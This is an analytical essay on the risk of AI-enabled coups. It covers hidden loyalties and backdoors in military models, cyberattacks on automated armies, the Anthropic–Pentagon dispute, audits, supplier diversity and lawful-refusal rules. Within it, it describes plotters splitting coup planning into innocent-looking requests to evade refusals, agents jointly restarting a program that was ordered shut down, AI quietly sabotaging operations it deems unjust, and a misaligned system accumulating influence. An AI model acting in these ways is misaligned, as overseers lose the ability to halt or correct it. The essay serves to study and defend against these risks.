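A small group could also seize power without any AI in the army, if it had far better AI than everyone else. This group could be executives of a leading company, or a few senior officials in a government that had merged the country's AI projects into one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. A person who alone controlled these copies could have them plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in a constitution or break into military networks.

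Hacking becomes more useful to a group trying to seize power as armies automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated military can disable it and give the attacker control of its weapons. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive whose robot workforce secretly builds an army of tiny drones. This seems less likely than a cyberattack, because factories need materials, electricity and time, and intelligence agencies look for secret weapons production. Davidson and colleagues reply that a company could openly build ordinary robot factories and convert them to make weapons only at the last moment.

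Checks fail here because nobody outside the group knows what the AI can do or how the group is using it. When the three researchers wrote their paper, no rule required American companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. Rival companies, intelligence agencies and the legislature would normally restrain such a group, but they can't do so unless they know about the danger.

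Restricting the release of an AI model becomes dangerous when a few people can use it without anyone else seeing what they do with it. *The Coup That Arrived Early* goes too far in arguing that a seizure of power began when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users under Project Glasswing. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend giving powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by April.

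### How haste makes these failures likelier

Armed forces are usually careful about who can give orders to their weapons, but a general who believes that enemy drones react within a second may fear that a six-month audit would lead to defeat. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes this pressure in smaller wars too. When commanders feel threatened, they value speed and autonomy more, so they give AI more information and power and interrupt it less. The Pentagon adopted its 30-day rule for new models even before the war with Iran began.

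Once a system is in service, as Claude was at the Pentagon, replacing it gets more expensive. This affects how much suspicion officials will tolerate. They have reason to drop a model when

chance of a hidden loyalty × harm it could do > cost of replacing the model

Suppose using a compromised model would do 100 units of harm. Rejecting the model before it enters service would do 5, so a 5% chance that it is compromised is enough to justify rejecting it. Two years later, the analysts who used to do the work have left and replacing the model would do 50 units of harm, so officials need to be 50% sure that it is compromised. In the worked example on auditing, an alarm was right 12% of the time. That would have been enough to stop the purchase but not to get the model removed two years later.

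The possible harm also grows as the model takes on more work, which should make officials stricter. But they can only guess at that harm, whereas a budget shows the cost of replacing the model.

### Towards the executive or towards the company

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave people reason to fear both a government with unrestricted AI and a company that the government depends on.

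The Pentagon considered going further than its demand for all lawful uses. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* reports that an official told Axios the government might force Anthropic to adapt its model "without any safeguards". A president could use such a model to watch political opponents, and it would not refuse. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* calls Hegseth's announcement of the designation "a power play aimed at destroying the company".

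Outsiders might never learn of such abuse. Contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any record of how the government uses their models, and legislators may lack access to secret programmes.

Officials also had reasons to fear the company. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Claude was the only frontier system known to be running on classified networks in February 2026. Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) described it as widely used for "mission-critical applications". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that Claude's published constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants it to behave, ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the organisations that use it, though the military version of Claude may differ.

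Leaders of AI companies have had the same worry about each other. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI emailed Elon Musk that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship". They warned him against a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. *The Enlightened Absolutists* reproduces the email.

In 2026 neither side was close to having this much power. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered, so it could bargain over the next version but not command anything. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but its forces still consisted mostly of people. But weakening either side strengthens the other. A contract that limits what officials may do with a company's model lets a private firm make public policy, while removing those limits also removes one of the few outside restraints on the officials.

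Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) notes the irony that after Anthropic helped persuade people that frontier AI was too powerful to spread freely, the government argued that anything so powerful could not be left to a private company. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) advise the public to trust neither side and to pass laws restricting the military uses it finds unacceptable. Such a law, if enforced, has the advantage of binding every supplier and every official.

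### A system that gains influence for itself

A misaligned system could gain power without serving any person. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes how reliance would help such a system by letting it learn more about its situation, giving it more ways to act, and letting it work longer without interruption. The paper also gives the counterargument that people can keep the power to override a system if they require human approval and can see what it is doing.

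Davidson and colleagues suggest that a coup could succeed with the help of AI that only appears loyal to the plotters, and that the AI could later push the new ruler aside. An audit for hidden goals would help against both this and a human plot, because the auditors don't need to know in advance who benefits.

A government can also lose the ability to stop a system even when no person or machine is seeking power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical military network run by five AI agents. The government orders a dangerous program to stop, and it does, but the order covers only the copies that existed at the time. The agents then bring the program back while each stays within its permissions. A scheduling agent, which keeps important programs available, classes the program as critical and creates a standby copy. A continuity agent, which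 restarts critical programs, then starts that copy.

No agent could have defeated the order alone, so an official who approved the agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Yet 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could have defeated it. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand rather than by experiment, so their result shows that this can happen but not how often it would. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's evaluation in July showed that real agents can combine in ways their developers did not plan.

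Sahoo and Shenk also distinguish losing human control from losing lawful control. A company or a faction of officers might be able to stop every machine on the network while the elected government could not. When an army tests its off switch, it should therefore test it on the whole network and check that it works for the people legally entitled to use it.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

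Davidson and colleagues want developers to restore the power of refusal by training AI to follow the law. The developer would write this rule into a model specification, a document describing how the model should behave, and train the model to refuse illegal orders. Several independent groups would then try to trick the model into helping with a coup, and the developer would fix any weaknesses they find.

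Plotters could get around this by dividing the work into requests that look innocent on their own. One officer might ask for the layout of a barracks, another for the guards' timetable and a third for the fastest route to the television station. No single conversation would look like planning for a coup, so the developer or the army also has to keep logs and have people review them for patterns across conversations.

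Requiring an AI to obey the law leaves another gap, because it could still create systems that don't. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of a general who tells an AI to make his new regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The AI complies because nobody has told it not to create such systems. The rules would have to forbid this separately.

Davidson and colleagues also want to limit how many weapons one person can command. An army could keep human officers in charge of small groups of machines, so a general would still need many people's cooperation. Or it could let large groups of them act together only when several officials approve. More tentatively, they suggest fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Each weapon would also have a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

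### Audits, shared access and oversight by the legislature

Auditors looking for secret loyalties need access to a model's internals and training records, and they must be independent of anyone who might benefit from those loyalties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the United States lacks this independence because every body that could check frontier models belongs to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign power or to the developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president.

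The executive also controls export licences, antitrust cases and large contracts, so a company might slant its models to please officials without being asked. As an example of such pressure, the Foundation cites the Biden administration's push for social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. It proposes that Congress create an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the GAO. Companies might welcome this, since they could tell an official that an outside evaluator would discover any loyalty planted in their models.

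This would close a gap, though a Congress controlled by the president's party might ignore a bad result. The evaluator would also have trouble proving its case. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no equivalent test that experts on all sides would accept. If the evaluator reported that an AI system was loyal to the president, the White House could find experts to dispute it.

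Legislators can also act before anyone suspects a particular model. Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell members of all major parties what their best models can do, who is using them and with how much computing power. They also want whistleblowers to have a safe way to report abuse. If legislators learned that three executives were using half of a company's computers for an unexplained project, they could at least ask about its purpose.

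Shared access is meant to prevent anyone from having a capability that nobody else can match. The right amount of sharing depends on what the AI can do:

- Planning and strategy tools should usually be public, since they help opponents of a coup as much as plotters.
- Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties watching how they use them.
- Weapons design should stay restricted, with more than one branch of government overseeing it.
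- Tools for AI research should be available to auditors and to many employees, so that executives cannot create loyalties that nobody else is able to detect.

Sharing a dangerous tool makes it easier to steal. Davidson and colleagues accept this risk and argue that a group of trusted users, such as auditors and officials from different branches, is safer than a single user.

### When three suppliers are safer than one

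Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy autonomous systems from several companies, so that one company's hidden loyalty would not be enough for a coup. Suppose each supplier's machines have a 5% chance of containing one. Three suppliers each provide a third of the force, and a plotter needs two-thirds of it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least two suppliers have one is

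3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

With a single supplier it would be 5%. Even 0.7% is probably too high, because two loyalties that arose separately would tend to serve different people.

Now suppose the three suppliers drew on a common source, and there is a 2% chance that it gave all of them the same hidden loyalty. Each also has a 3.1% chance of a flaw of its own, so the total for each supplier is still 5%.

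| Share of the force the plotter needs | One supplier | Three with independent flaws | Three with a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Two-thirds | 5% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| All of it | 5% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The common source makes it about 160 times more likely that all three suppliers fail together, although each is as safe as before. The top row shows that if a third of the force is enough to seize power, extra suppliers increase the danger, because any one of them could provide that third. A few battalions have been enough in the past when the others stayed out, so the army would need the remaining two-thirds to be ready to resist.

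Different suppliers' models can end up sharing a flaw. Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites, so a few hundred tampered documents could reach all of them. One developer may also distil another's model by training its own on the other's outputs. A loyalty that affects many answers could pass to the new model this way, but a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered is less likely to be passed on, because ordinary outputs would rarely show it.

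Davidson and colleagues also warn that if contractors use the same company's AI to design their weapons, that company could subvert them all. MacAskill and Davidson expect the few leading developers to copy one another's methods for shaping how models behave.

The Pentagon's eight suppliers on classified networks may thus offer less protection than eight independent suppliers would, particularly if some mainly host other companies' models. Contracting officers should ask each supplier where its training data came from, whether it distilled another model and which AI tools its engineers used.

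They could also compare the models' mistakes. If two models each fail 5% of test cases independently, both should fail on only 0.25% of cases. If both fail on 2%, the models may have something in common. That would be a good reason to investigate, though not proof, since some cases are hard for every model.

### Obedience in war

Soldiers may object that a weapon that can refuse an order is a bad weapon. If an army gives its machines 100,000 orders a day and they wrongly refuse one in 10,000, that is ten wrong refusals a day. Any of these could get people killed, and the coup that the refusals are meant to guard against may never happen.

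The army could reduce this drawback by having the machines refuse only a narrow set of orders, such as orders to use force against the country's own legislature. Such a rule would almost never apply in a war abroad, and machines that followed it would be more predictable than machines with a general sense of justice. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI that sabotages a military operation because it reasonably believes the operation is unjust. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's model that follows every instruction. They contrast this with an AI that follows clear rules written with both parties' input and tested in public.

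Zvi gives a different reply in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, arguing that trying to train an AI to obey all orders risks making it misaligned more generally. This is plausible because in Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in other situations, though the experiments did not test training models to obey.

### Who decides what is lawful

An AI system that follows the law needs some way to interpret it. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways and find a danger in each. If the system follows what the author of a rule meant, that author gains too much power. If it always defers to its prediction of what a court would decide, the judges could stage a coup. If it interprets the law for itself, somebody will find a loophole. The researchers recommend testing models on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases and choosing the rules that least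 often fail badly.

Even a real crisis may be unclear at first. South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, which the constitution allows in some emergencies. An instruction to follow the law would not have settled what a machine should do that night. A sensible default might be to use no force while the president, the legislature and the courts disagree about whether an order is legal. This would keep machines from carrying out a coup, but also from helping to stop one.

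The people who write the rules are at present mostly employees of the AI companies, as Lawfare notes in an article on how governments might try to influence them. This is another reason for legislators to agree on the few rules that concern coups.

### Whether institutions would resist

A sceptic could point out that stable democracies have long resisted coups. Their officers are loyal to the constitution, and their armies avoid putting one person in command of everything. The courts have also ruled against the executive when it overreached, as Judge Lin did in the Anthropic case.

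This is persuasive for the next few years, while people still fill the ranks, but less so as machines replace them. The resistance in Moscow and Seoul came from human commanders who refused orders. Hadshar, quoted in Qureshi's summary of an interview with her, adds that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a leader with a vast AI workforce might get around them before anyone could respond. Courts, for example, took six months to reach the two main rulings in the Anthropic litigation.

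### How much evidence there is

Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for the risk rests on history, early experiments and hypothetical scenarios. Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but do not quantify it in their main argument. Estimating it would require multiplying several guesses, such as how far armies will automate, whether an AI system's secret loyalty would escape detection, whether anyone would attempt a coup and whether resistance would fail. If each of these four guesses could be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81.

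*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone isn't enough to show that catastrophe would follow, and that a convincing account must explain why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. The argument about openly loyal machines meets this standard fairly well, because it is clear who used to refuse orders and why they would be gone. The secret drone army scenario meets it less well, because intelligence agencies, rival companies and the company's suppliers would all have to overlook the army.

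Precautions such as independent suppliers and careful audits can be justified even on thin evidence of a coup risk, because they also protect an army from ordinary faults. Measures meant mainly to stop a coup, such as giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, need stronger evidence because they have larger downsides.

### What changed in 2026

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered contracts among the most promising safeguards, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, contracts look like a much weaker restraint on an executive. A University of Oxford commentary argues that, in any case, procurement can't fill the gaps in existing law on domestic surveillance.

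The Pentagon has also moved towards their advice by adding suppliers, though mainly to reduce its dependence on one company. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to force concessions from the government. But it also makes it easier for officials to replace a company that refuses an improper request, unless every supplier has to follow the same rule.

None of the three authors appears to have withdrawn the argument, but two have broadened it. Davidson's work with MacAskill puts more weight on agreeing in advance how AI should behave, with support from people with military and political power, so that they don't later discard a model for refusing. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how a small group could take control without a coup. In this scenario, elections continue and people are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide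 foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Tests of military systems would not detect this, because the group would not need the army.
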